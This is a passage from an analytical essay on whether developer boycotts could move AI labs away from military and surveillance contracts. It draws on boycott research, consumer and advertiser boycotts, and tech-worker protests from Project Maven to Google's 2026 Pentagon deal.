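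The more practical worry for developers is that an investor could push a lab to loosen its limits. Neither authority examined this. The 2026 dispute is slightly reassuring, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though Amazon and Google, which both held stakes in the company, were prepared to accept similar ones.

### Leaving for an open-weight model

Open-weight models are the only alternative that doesn't require paying a lab, and they are good enough for a lot of work. In the summer of 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* described them as catching up to "only a few months behind" the best closed models. The strongest come from Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, both built for long agent tasks, were the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of work from closed models on Vercel's gateway.

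A few months can still matter a lot for a coding agent, where customers pay heavily for the best, but they probably don't matter for summarising support tickets.

A developer can use such a model in three ways. The first is to buy access from the Chinese maker, though this sends customers' data to a Chinese company. The second is to pay another company to host the model. OpenRouter listed 131 companies hosting models in 2026, up from 78 a year earlier, so a developer can avoid both the maker and the big American clouds. The third is to run the model on their own or rented hardware.

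Open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway cost about a seventh as much as the leading labs' tokens. At that price, the hypothetical agent that costs $40,000 a month in API fees would cost about $5,700 if the new model needed no more tokens for the same work. The saving would be smaller with Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The closed labs have been cutting prices too. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by late summer, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

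Running the model privately costs more than many developers expect, because they pay for the hardware even when it is idle. Suppose a large model fits on one server with eight AI chips, each rented for $3 an hour (an invented but plausible price). The server costs about $17,500 a month, or $35,000 with a second one to cover failures. Even without the cost of maintaining the servers, that is only slightly less than the agent's $40,000 bill and nearly nine times the $4,000 bill for ticket summaries. Using a hosted model is the realistic option for most firms.

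So far, firms have more often added open-weight models to the AI they buy than replaced other models with them. Ramp estimates the use of open-weight models from payments to platforms that serve many models, including some closed ones, so it probably overestimates that use. In August, 6.4% of businesses that spent money on AI paid such a platform. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of the businesses that paid one in June also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee that month, compared with $10.59 for the median AI-spending business. Businesses buying AI for the first time still chose the American labs.

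Armies also use open-weight models, and the makers can do little to stop them. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no account to close. Two of the eight firms with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, NVIDIA and Reflection, also develop open-weight models. A developer who runs an open-weight model can refuse to pay for military AI, but armies can use the same model.

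The developer also can't put much pressure on the maker by leaving later. Someone who downloads a model pays its maker nothing, so the maker loses no revenue when that person stops using it. Even the open-weight labs that sell access themselves earn little from each user. In July, four of them handled 36% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but received less than 9% of the spending. If DeepSeek signed a contract that its American users hated, the ones who pay an independent host could all leave without reducing DeepSeek's revenue.

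## When have boycotts changed what companies do?

Companies sometimes give in to boycotts that barely reduce their sales. That is encouraging for developers, because few of them spend enough for a lab to notice losing their business.

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, has done much of the research on when companies concede. His *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) covers boycotts of American companies reported in major US newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) gave in to the boycotters' demands, according to a summary from King's business school quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. King's later work with Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Sarah Soule found a lower rate, about 22% of 210 boycotts between 1993 and 2009, according to Kellogg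 Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015). That sample drew on press releases as well as articles, so it probably includes more obscure boycotts.

The concessions that boycotts win are often ones a company can make quickly. In 2001, Toyota ran an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth, and Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott. Toyota soon pulled the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses (King 2011, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*).

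### Why press coverage predicts concessions better than sales

In the 2008 study, companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of press attention, and the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently fallen. A recent fall in sales made no significant difference. King argues that managers see a boycott mainly as a threat to the company's image, so they want to stop the damage if that image is already suffering, but feel safe enough to ignore the boycott if the company's reputation is strong.

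King tested whether a drop in sales before the boycott, rather than during it, made companies readier to concede. The study therefore doesn't show that reputation matters more than sales, though people often retell its result that way. Companies rarely publish what a boycott cost them, so nobody can say how the effect of a 2% loss compares with that of a week of bad press.

King says in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little impact on revenue, partly because the people boycotting, such as animal rights activists boycotting KFC, were never big customers. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* reports that he also compared the purchases of people who believed they had joined a boycott with those of people who hadn't supported it, and found no difference. Developers' pledges to leave a lab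 are therefore weak evidence that they will leave.

King (2011) studied how investors react to boycotts. For 177 company-boycott pairs, King predicted each company's share price from its usual relationship with the market, then compared that prediction with the actual price on the day of the announcement and the day after. On average, the actual price was 0.46% below the prediction. But the results varied so widely (the standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points) that this average is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the companies did better than expected.

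Share prices reacted worse to each new article about a boycott, by 0.63 percentage points for every article that had already appeared, reaching a fall of about 2.8% for the boycotts with the most coverage. Few boycotts got that much coverage, and the average target received only 0.59 further articles across five national newspapers in the six months after the initial announcement. Boycotts organised by large groups received more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as those organised by informal groups, and a celebrity's support nearly quadrupled follow-up coverage.

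Companies that don't concede may try to improve their image in other ways. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, matched 221 boycotted companies with others of similar size and reputation that weren't being boycotted. They counted the press releases in which each company advertised its good deeds, such as donations or environmental programmes, in the six months before and after the boycott began. The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.4 releases to 3.4, while the others' fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with 12% more releases. None of the releases mentioned the boycott, and the companies weren't donating noticeably larger sums than before.

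A lab under pressure over a military contract might likewise announce grants for schools or free access for charities. That would suggest the lab had noticed the pressure, but developers would have to check the contract to see whether anything had changed.

Some changes take years. King, McDonnell and Soule followed 300 large companies and found that the companies activists targeted most often were the most likely to make small early reforms, such as a board committee on social responsibility, that led to larger ones. Nike spent much of the 1980s and 1990s denying responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After campus protests in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct, began auditing the factories, and set up a responsibility committee in 2001. Such committees became more common generally (about 13% of the 300 companies had one in 1993 and 28% in 2009), so activists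 can't be credited with all of them. OpenAI's July 2026 principles for government work may turn out to be an early reform of this kind, since its staff can now quote them in arguments about the next contract.

### Boycotts that never reached the newspapers

King found boycotts by searching national newspapers, which leaves out boycotts they didn't cover, and those almost certainly succeed less often. To use invented figures, if newspapers covered one boycott in ten and one in twenty of the rest won something, the overall success rate would be about 8%, not 37%. The sample also leaves out companies that gave in before anyone announced a boycott, which biases the success rate downward. Baron's theory suggests there may be many such companies.

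McDonnell and King argue that leaving out boycotts that the press ignored makes their estimate of the effect of coverage too low, if anything, because the targets of those boycotts probably did nothing. This is reasonable, but reporters don't choose boycotts at random. The grievances they find compelling probably also involve conduct that managers find hard to defend, so some of the apparent effect of coverage may come from the grievances themselves.

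The samples are also old, ending in 2005 and 2009, and boycotts have since become much easier to start online. In 2017 King wondered whether the growing number of boycotts was diluting their effect, and suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out".

### Four boycotts that economists measured

Economists have tried to measure what individual boycotts did to sales, and they don't always agree.

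**French wine, 2003.** Americans angry at France's opposition to the Iraq war called for a boycott of French wine. Chavis and Leslie studied supermarket sales in four cities and estimated that sales fell 13% over the first six months after the war began. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, used data on nearly 4,700 wines across the country. French wine's share of revenue dropped from 3.11% to 2.55%, but they found no effect from the boycott after allowing for the usual fall in sales after the holidays and a decline that had been going on for years.

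Ashenfelter and colleagues make a good case against the simpler of Chavis and Leslie's two methods, which ignored the holidays, but they did not test the other, which accounted for them. Their data also stop in May 2003, so they could have missed a boycott that took hold slowly. The true effect was probably between nothing and 13%, and it didn't last. France did not change its position on the war, and the winemakers who would have lost money had no say in it.

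**Goya, 2020.** The chief executive of Goya, a food company popular with Latino Americans, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott and supporters for a "buycott", a campaign to buy Goya products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that posts and press coverage about the boycott outnumbered those about the buycott, yet Goya's sales rose 22% overall and 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase was gone within three weeks. According to SciTechDaily, a modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks, but Latino customers, the company's core market, didn't buy less. The chief executive refused to apologise.

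Most of the new Goya customers didn't come back. Anthropic's growth after its quarrel with the Pentagon looks more lasting, because its share of Ramp's business customers was still higher in October 2026 than in April. Some of those customers may have first tried Claude to reward Anthropic, but most of them probably stayed because they like the product.

**Bud Light, 2023.** Conservatives stopped buying Bud Light in April 2023 after the brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu estimated in Harvard Business Review a year later that sales in the boycott's first three months were more than a quarter below the same months of earlier years. Bud Light lost its place as America's best-selling beer and had not recovered by the following spring. Its owner, Anheuser-Busch, put two marketing executives on leave and went back to advertising around sport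 and country music.

The Bud Light boycott is the clearest recent case of lost sales followed by a change in conduct. The brand's drinkers included many conservatives, and they could buy a nearly identical beer from the same shelf at the same price, whereas few API customers can switch providers that easily.

**Tesla, 2022 to 2025.** *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly car registrations in more Democratic and more Republican counties to estimate how Elon Musk's politics affected Tesla's US sales. It estimates that without this effect, sales between October 2022 and April 2025 would have been 67% to 83% higher, or 1 to 1.26 million more cars. Rival makers' electric and hybrid sales rose 17% to 22% as buyers switched. The effect grew over time. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) quotes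 the study's estimate that Tesla's sales in the first quarter of 2025 would otherwise have been about 150% higher.

Industry analysts who spoke to Axios were sceptical. The estimate implies that Tesla would otherwise have sold about a million cars a year in the US, 50% more than in 2023, its best year. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have made that many. A more basic problem is that Democratic and Republican counties differ in ways other than politics. If rivals' new electric cars appealed mostly to city drivers, for example, some of the sales Tesla lost to them would look like a reaction to Musk. Even half the estimate would be far larger than any plausible effect on French wine.

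Tesla's investors had pleaded with Musk to step back from his government job, according to Fortune (2025). He left it at the end of May 2025, but the appointment had a 130-day limit anyway, and he didn't stop making political statements. Huge losses over two and a half years therefore changed his conduct only a little, if at all. Musk's control of the company probably helps explain this. Several AI labs also have founders or chief executives whom outside investors can't easily overrule.

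### Cottage cheese

The Israeli cottage cheese boycott of 2011 is one of the best-documented successes. The price had risen by more than 45% since the government lifted price controls in 2006. In June 2011 Itzik Alrov started a boycott on Facebook, and more than 100,000 people quickly joined (Bush 2015, *June 29*). Tnuva, which controlled 70% of the dairy market, cut its price before the end of the month.

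*Consumers' activism* (Hendel, Lach and Spiegel, 2017) estimated that demand for cottage cheese at the start of the boycott would have been 30% higher without it. Prices were still low six years later, long after people had gone back to buying it. Shoppers had become more sensitive to price and more willing to switch brands, but not enough to explain such low prices. Hendel and colleagues concluded that the dairies kept prices low because they feared another public backlash.

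Yakov Bart, a marketing professor quoted in Mello-Klein (2023), in *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?*, says that boycotts of companies with a lot of market power succeed less often. Tnuva had a great deal of it and gave in within weeks. Several things made this boycott easier than most:

- The boycotters wanted a lower price, which Tnuva could deliver overnight, and anyone could check it in the shop.
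- Doing without cottage cheese for a few weeks is not much of a sacrifice.
- The boycotters gained from winning. People who boycott over a military contract mostly act for others, so they have less reason to keep going.

American bank customers won a similar concession that year when Bank of America and three other banks dropped a planned $5 monthly debit card fee after a boycott, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cottage cheese and the economics of social media protests* (2015).

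### When the customers are businesses

Companies sometimes join boycotts of their own suppliers. strategy+business' *When Companies Become Social Activists* mentions Nordstrom and H&M, which in 2004 joined a boycott over how Australia's wool industry treated sheep, and Walmart, which in 2008 joined a protest against child labour in Uzbekistan's cotton fields. The wool industry promised to end the disputed practice by 2010, then abandoned the deadline in 2009. So a firm that gives in to a boycott may later break its promise, just as the boycotters may break theirs.

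Advertisers are a closer match to API customers, because they buy a service continuously and can raise or cut their spending at any time. In April 2017 dozens of companies pulled their advertisements from Bill O'Reilly's programme on Fox News after The New York Times reported on settlements with women who had accused him of harassment. Fox dropped O'Reilly less than three weeks later. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) reported that the parent company's shares had fallen almost 6% since the article appeared. Fox had said the advertisers were moving their spending to its other programmes, so it was losing little revenue directly, but it risked losing its relationship with companies that didn't want their names next to O'Reilly's.

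The boycott of Facebook in July 2020 was much larger and achieved less. Civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising for a month to push Facebook to act against hate speech, and more than 1,000 did. But Facebook had over nine million advertisers, and it told investors that the 100 largest supplied only 16% of its revenue. Revenue in the following quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook agreed to an outside audit of how it handled hate speech and to hire a civil rights executive, which met a small part of the organisers' ten demands. In October it banned Holocaust denial, which campaigners had wanted for years, although many of the advertisers had returned by then.

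Advertisers did far more damage to Twitter, which Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X. Many large brands left after he cut content moderation staff, and in July 2023 he wrote that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. IBM, Apple and Disney paused their spending that November after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. He publicly told the departing advertisers that he didn't want them back, and X later sued some companies. X did give advertisers tools to keep their ads away from certain kinds of posts, which dealt with the advertisers' own problem without restoring the moderation Musk had cut.

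The labs' business revenue is concentrated, more like Twitter's than Facebook's. The top 1% of business customers supply most of it and could do serious damage by leaving together. But they are unlikely to do so. Advertisers can pause for a month and lose little, while a developer's product stops working if they stop paying for the model. Advertisers also leave largely to protect their own brands, because people see their names beside offensive posts. A developer's users usually don't know which model they are using or what else its maker sells.

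### Would an API boycott meet the conditions?

Boycotts seem to succeed most often when they make a specific demand that the company can meet on its own, customers have an easy substitute, the press pays attention, and the company loses little by giving in. The table gives rough judgements of how well the cases above meet each condition except press attention, since all of these boycotts were in the news.

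| Boycott | Demand the company could meet alone | Easy substitute | Cheap to give in | Conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota advertisement, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| French wine, 2003 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cottage cheese, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Yes |
| Debit card fee, 2011 | Yes | Partly | Fairly | Yes |
| Fox and O'Reilly, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goya, 2020 | Yes (an apology) | Yes | Yes | No |
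| Facebook, 2020 | Partly | Partly | No | A little |
| Bud Light, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X, 2022–23 | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Tesla, 2022–25 | Yes | Partly | No | A little |
| A lab's "any lawful use" contract | Partly | Depends on the product | No | – |

The conditions come partly from these cases, so the table can illustrate them but can't test them. Two cases don't fit well. Goya met every condition, but its chief executive didn't back down, probably because sales went up. Fox gave up one of its most valuable presenters, which was expensive.

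Developers boycotting an API could make a specific demand, such as a contract clause against tracking people with purchased data. OpenAI added such a clause in March 2026, though QuitGPT's demand about autonomous weapons was not met. But a lab can't rewrite a contract alone. It can only refuse to sign or persuade the Pentagon to change the terms. The public also can't read most of the contract, whereas any shopper could see the price of cottage cheese.

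Switching providers is easy for only some developers, and replacing the model behind an agent is much harder than buying a different beer. A boycott limited to new projects would be easier to join, but the lab would lose growth instead of existing revenue, and reporters would have less to write about.

Press attention is the hardest condition for developers to meet, because nobody outside a lab sees an API account close. King's results suggest developers would do better to work through an established organisation than an informal petition. A lab whose reputation has just fallen, such as OpenAI in March 2026, is also a better target.

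A highly admired lab might also be worth targeting for the press coverage. In the 2011 study, boycotts of the most admired companies got 4.4 times as much follow-up coverage as boycotts of unranked ones, though investors initially took them less seriously. King says in Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) that such companies are better off conceding early. Most labs are too new for anyone to know whether they would behave the same way.

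The main risk to a lab of giving in is that the government may retaliate. Public officials usually keep their distance from boycotted companies. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes research showing that politicians refund more of a company's campaign donations after a boycott. But people boycotting an AI lab over military or surveillance sales object to something the government asked for. None of the companies that gave in to the boycotts above had to worry about a government punishing them for it.

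## What has moved technology firms on military and surveillance work?

The companies in those boycotts mostly sold things like beer, cars and advertising space. Technology firms have also sometimes given way when protesters objected to their dealings with an army, a police force or a border agency, but seldom because other customers threatened to leave. The firm changed course in five of the nine cases below, which run from 2018 to 2026.

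### Chef and the deleted code

Chef, a Seattle company, sold software that automatically sets up and updates a business's servers. On 17 September 2019, critics on Twitter drew attention to its contract with ICE, the US deportation agency, which was under heavy criticism over migrant detention and the separation of children from their parents. The one-year contract was worth $95,500, according to Business Insider's *IT automation startup Chef says it will not renew its contract*.

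Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, had written several free packages of code that Chef's software downloaded from a public registry. Two days after the contract became public, he removed them, and some customers' systems stopped working because they could no longer download the packages. Vargo's *Chef Sugar* notice (2019), which he left in place of one package, offered to restore the code if Chef cancelled the contract. It also advised paying customers to tell their sales representatives that they disapproved.

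Barry Crist, Chef's chief executive, emailed the staff the same day. Crist (2019), in *Chef's Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors*, admitted that the removal had affected a number of customers' production systems, but defended the contract. He called family separation wrong, but he had decided on principle to work with government institutions whether or not he agreed with their policies, and he did not think Chef should pick which agencies deserved its software. He added that money was not a factor, which is plausible. Progress, which bought Chef a year later, put Chef's recurring revenue at over $70 million a year, so the ICE contract brought in about 0.14% of it.

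Vargo's leverage over Chef didn't last long. Open-source licences let anyone copy the code, and DevClass reported that Chef quickly did so, at first without crediting him. The Seattle Globalist's *Seattle tech firm to end ICE contracts after developer deletes code* describes the company restoring service with older versions of his packages.

Crist reversed himself on Monday 23 September, even though the outage was over. In a second email, which Chef published, he promised not to renew the contracts with ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) when they expired over the following year. Chef would fulfil both contracts until then and give charities an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from them. Crist apologised for not taking a position earlier and thanked employees who had "constructively advocated" for a change over the past year.

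A year of polite advocacy by staff had achieved nothing, and then Chef gave way within a week. Vargo's protest and the publicity came together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. But Chef had already replaced the code when it conceded, so Vargo was no longer withholding anything it needed. The order of events suggests to me that he turned an internal argument into a public one, which embarrassed a company that depended on programmers' goodwill.

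Vargo had asked paying customers, who suffered the damage, to complain. But in two emails, Crist mentioned customers only as victims of the outage and credited employees with the change.

Chef's promise applied only to renewals, so ICE kept the software until its contract ran out. It is less clear whether the promise still held after Crist left, since a new owner had no obvious duty to keep it.

### GitHub and the same agency

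GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers store and share code, faced almost the same demand a few weeks later and refused. ICE had bought a licence for the version of GitHub that customers run on their own servers, and renewed it in 2019. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, told staff the purchase was worth less than $200,000 and did not matter financially. Employees wrote an open letter, several resigned, speakers withdrew from GitHub's annual conference, and open-source developers published their own letter. GitHub kept the contract through 2020 and pledged $500,000 to groups that help immigrants.

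GitHub was therefore willing to pay more than twice the licence's value rather than cancel it. Friedman argued that a company selling a general tool shouldn't require customers to say what they make with it, and compared GitHub to Microsoft Word. Microsoft, which had owned GitHub since 2018, sold far larger services to the government, and dropping one agency over its conduct would have invited demands to cancel those too. Chef also had government customers, but it had no parent company with that much government business to protect.

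The protesters also had less leverage. GitHub still worked, and programmers who moved a project elsewhere lost contact with the people who found and contributed to it on GitHub, so most of those who signed letters stayed.

### Project Maven

The case activists cite most often is Google's 2018 retreat from Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. The Next Web reports that roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and that the contract was worth a few million dollars. The employees wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building "warfare technology", as quoted in In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. About a dozen people resigned. Outside researchers wrote in support, and technology workers made the same demand of IBM, Microsoft and Amazon in a separate petition,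 according to Fortune (2018).

Google let its Maven contract expire and published its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Later in 2018, it also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because of the new principles. Google probably had more than a few million dollars at stake in Maven itself, because its sales staff hoped for as much as $250 million a year, according to internal emails that The Intercept obtained in 2018.

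Withholding their labor gave the staff leverage because Google was competing with other large technology companies for a small pool of machine-learning researchers. Their victory was limited, though, because Palantir took over the work and Google withdrew the pledge in 2025, after about seven years.

### Two retreats from facial recognition

Amazon sold Rekognition, a service that matches faces in photographs, to American police forces. Civil rights groups and some Amazon staff began objecting in 2018. That year the American Civil Liberties Union found that the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. In 2019, researchers at MIT found that an Amazon model misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women in nearly a third of cases. Amazon disputed both tests and kept selling Rekognition. At its shareholder meeting in May 2019, a proposal to stop sales to governments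 won about 2% of the vote.

On 10 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would bar police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for a year. It hoped this would give Congress time to pass rules. IBM had just left the facial recognition business, and the next day Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until there was a national law. Congress passed no such law, and Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021.

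Amazon gave up very little by halting police use of Rekognition's face matching in criminal investigations, and it kept selling Rekognition for other purposes. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known police user, was paying about $7 a month for its searches, according to The Washington Post. Amazon also stood to gain from national rules, because cities had begun passing their own bans and a single law would have been easier to work under.

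Microsoft sold its stake in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition start-up, after a news story about how the start-up's software was being used. Microsoft's venture fund had joined a $74 million investment in AnyVision in 2019. That October, NBC News reported that the Israeli military was using the software for covert surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Campaigners called on Microsoft to divest, and Microsoft hired a team under the former US attorney general Eric Holder to investigate.

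In March 2020, the investigators reported that AnyVision's software ran at border checkpoints, but that the evidence did not support the claim of a mass surveillance programme. Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in facial recognition, saying that a minority investor can't control how a company's technology is used. This went further than the investigators' findings required. But AnyVision kept its technology and customers, and Microsoft lost only one small holding.

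### Microsoft, Google and the Israeli military

Microsoft's employees found it harder to change the company's own sales. A group called No Azure for Apartheid formed in 2024 to end Microsoft's cloud contracts with the Israeli military. Hossam Nasr, one of the organisers, told In These Times that Microsoft fired him the day after he held a vigil on its campus that October. In May 2025, Microsoft reported that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

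On 6 August, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft opened a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself, because its privacy rules kept it from reading its customer's files.

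The article led to a concession in seven weeks, after well over a year of protest had produced none. The protests probably helped, because staff were still occupying Smith's office in late August. But the article forced a choice on managers that the protesters couldn't. Microsoft's terms already barred mass surveillance of civilians, so once reporters had documented the use, managers had to either enforce the rule or visibly abandon it. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was planning to move the data to Amazon.

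Google and Amazon would have found it harder to make the same choice. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the contract forbids both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if its use breaks their ordinary terms. Under those terms, Google had already given up the right to do what its staff demanded when they held sit-ins at its offices in April 2024. The company fired about 50 people and kept the contract.

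### Spotify and Helsing

In June 2025, Prima Materia, an investment firm that Spotify founder Daniel Ek co-founded, led a €600 million investment in Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones. Ek was also Helsing's chairman. Some musicians, including Deerhoof, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and Massive Attack, moved to take their songs off Spotify, and some listeners cancelled their subscriptions.

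Ek kept his investment in Helsing. Spotify had 281 million paying subscribers that autumn, 12% more than a year before. Spotify, the target of the protest, didn't own the stake, so it could truthfully answer that it had no part in Helsing. Helsing replied that Europe was using its technology only for deterrence and for Ukraine's defence against Russia.

This is the case most like a customer boycott of an AI lab, and it had no visible effect. Listeners can change streaming services in an afternoon, far more easily than a developer can move an agent to another provider, but most of them either didn't know about the investment or didn't mind it.

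### Google signs in 2026

Google faced another Pentagon deal eight years after Maven, and this time its managers did not back down. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI unit, spent two months trying to stop the deal from the inside. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives only his side, and readers can't check his descriptions of private meetings, but it is the most detailed record from any of the labs of how staff pressure operated and failed.

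Turner began with Google's cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, after federal agents shot and killed two people in January. He reasoned that a hundred resignations by ordinary engineers would not worry Google, because its AI work depends on a few people who are very hard to replace. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the project that builds its Gemini models. Dean and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, had both signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

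By late February the campaign had turned to the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" terms. Around 250 staff signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's two limits. In March, Dean and 17 other DeepMind employees signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Turner also wrote 25 pages of model contract terms. They would have required human control over each use of force and banned AI profiling of people who weren't already under investigation, while allowing missile defence, logistics and most intelligence work. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the terms, but Turner never heard their verdict.

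On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). Google signed a deal allowing its AI in such work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

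Google accepted loose wording on surveillance and weapons, and also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that he reads this as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. He found no such duty in the published parts of OpenAI's contract.

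Several people resigned. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, gave notice in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). "Proactively harming people is not something that I can or will be involved with," he wrote, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October over the Pentagon contract and Project Nimbus. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). None of these resignations is known to have changed the Pentagon contract.

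### Why the staff had less power than in 2018

A smaller share of Google's staff objected this time. The 2018 petition had about 4,000 signatures when Google's parent company employed some 85,000 people, or nearly 5%. The April 2026 letter eventually had about a thousand signatures, by the estimate of one researcher who spoke to Nolan, when the company had roughly 190,000 employees, or 0.5%. The company has also made organising harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google did not announce the contract to its staff, and some had never heard of the letter.

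Layoffs across the industry had also weakened engineers' bargaining position. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could point out that it was doing nothing unusual.

The 2018 victory had a lasting effect that the protesters didn't intend. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven, and that the employees' court brief added to their doubts. Turner counts this as a small success for his campaign. But the doubts also gave Google a reason to offer the Pentagon more generous terms, so they may have contributed to the loose wording. The reporting doesn't show which effect was larger.

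Google's ethics reviewers did stop one military project that winter. The company had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and withdrew on 11 February. It cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web, relaying records first reviewed by Bloomberg, reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Reviewers can reject a specific project like a drone swarm, but a contract for any lawful use of a general model gives them no particular use to examine, as Turner points out. The Pentagon also has no reason to tell Google later what it did with the model.

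Nobody has tested Turner's idea that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal. He infers from the final terms that Dean never threatened to leave, which is plausible but unproven. Dean, Google's most admired engineer, did leave in August to found a start-up, and Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive the same day (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026)). But Dean hadn't publicly tied his departure to the contract, so it put no pressure on Google over the deal.

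According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), DeepMind's London staff are about to vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people, and its organisers want a contractual right to refuse work on ethical grounds, including work on technology that helps militaries automate killing. Unlike a petition, a clause in a collective agreement would bind Google. It would protect people who refuse a task, but it wouldn't stop Google from giving the task to someone else or selling a finished model to an army.

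### The case for supplying democratic governments

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, and did not present the contract as a concession to pressure. A spokeswoman quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* described Google as part of a broad group of companies supporting national security. She said Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

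Hassabis gave a fuller defence in an interview that Turner reproduces. He argued that the world has become much more dangerous, that nobody can take it for granted that democratic values will win, and that companies in democracies therefore need to work with their governments. He said DeepMind's test is whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm, within international law and human rights. He has also argued that people who care about safety do more good by taking part in decisions as each issue comes up than by writing fixed rules years in advance, which will probably draw the lines in the wrong places.

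Others argue that governments should decide, because voters choose them and courts and legislatures restrain them. On this view, a supplier that vetoes lawful policy substitutes its own judgement for the public's. Crist first took roughly this position at Chef, and he wanted it to outlast any one president. Microsoft's Smith argued in 2018 that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and that a company that withdraws from military work loses its voice in the debate over how that technology is used. Supporters of Helsing can point to Ukraine, where refusing to build weapons would mostly help the invader.

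I find much of this persuasive as an argument for selling to democratic armies, but much less so as an argument for selling on any terms. Turner replies to Hassabis that even if democracies must adopt military AI to survive, a lab can supply missile defence and logistics and still refuse to power untargeted profiling. Anthropic took nearly that position. Turner also notes that Google's contract contains no binding limit, so it's hard to see what the people with a seat at the table obtained. They may have prevented something worse, but nobody outside can check.

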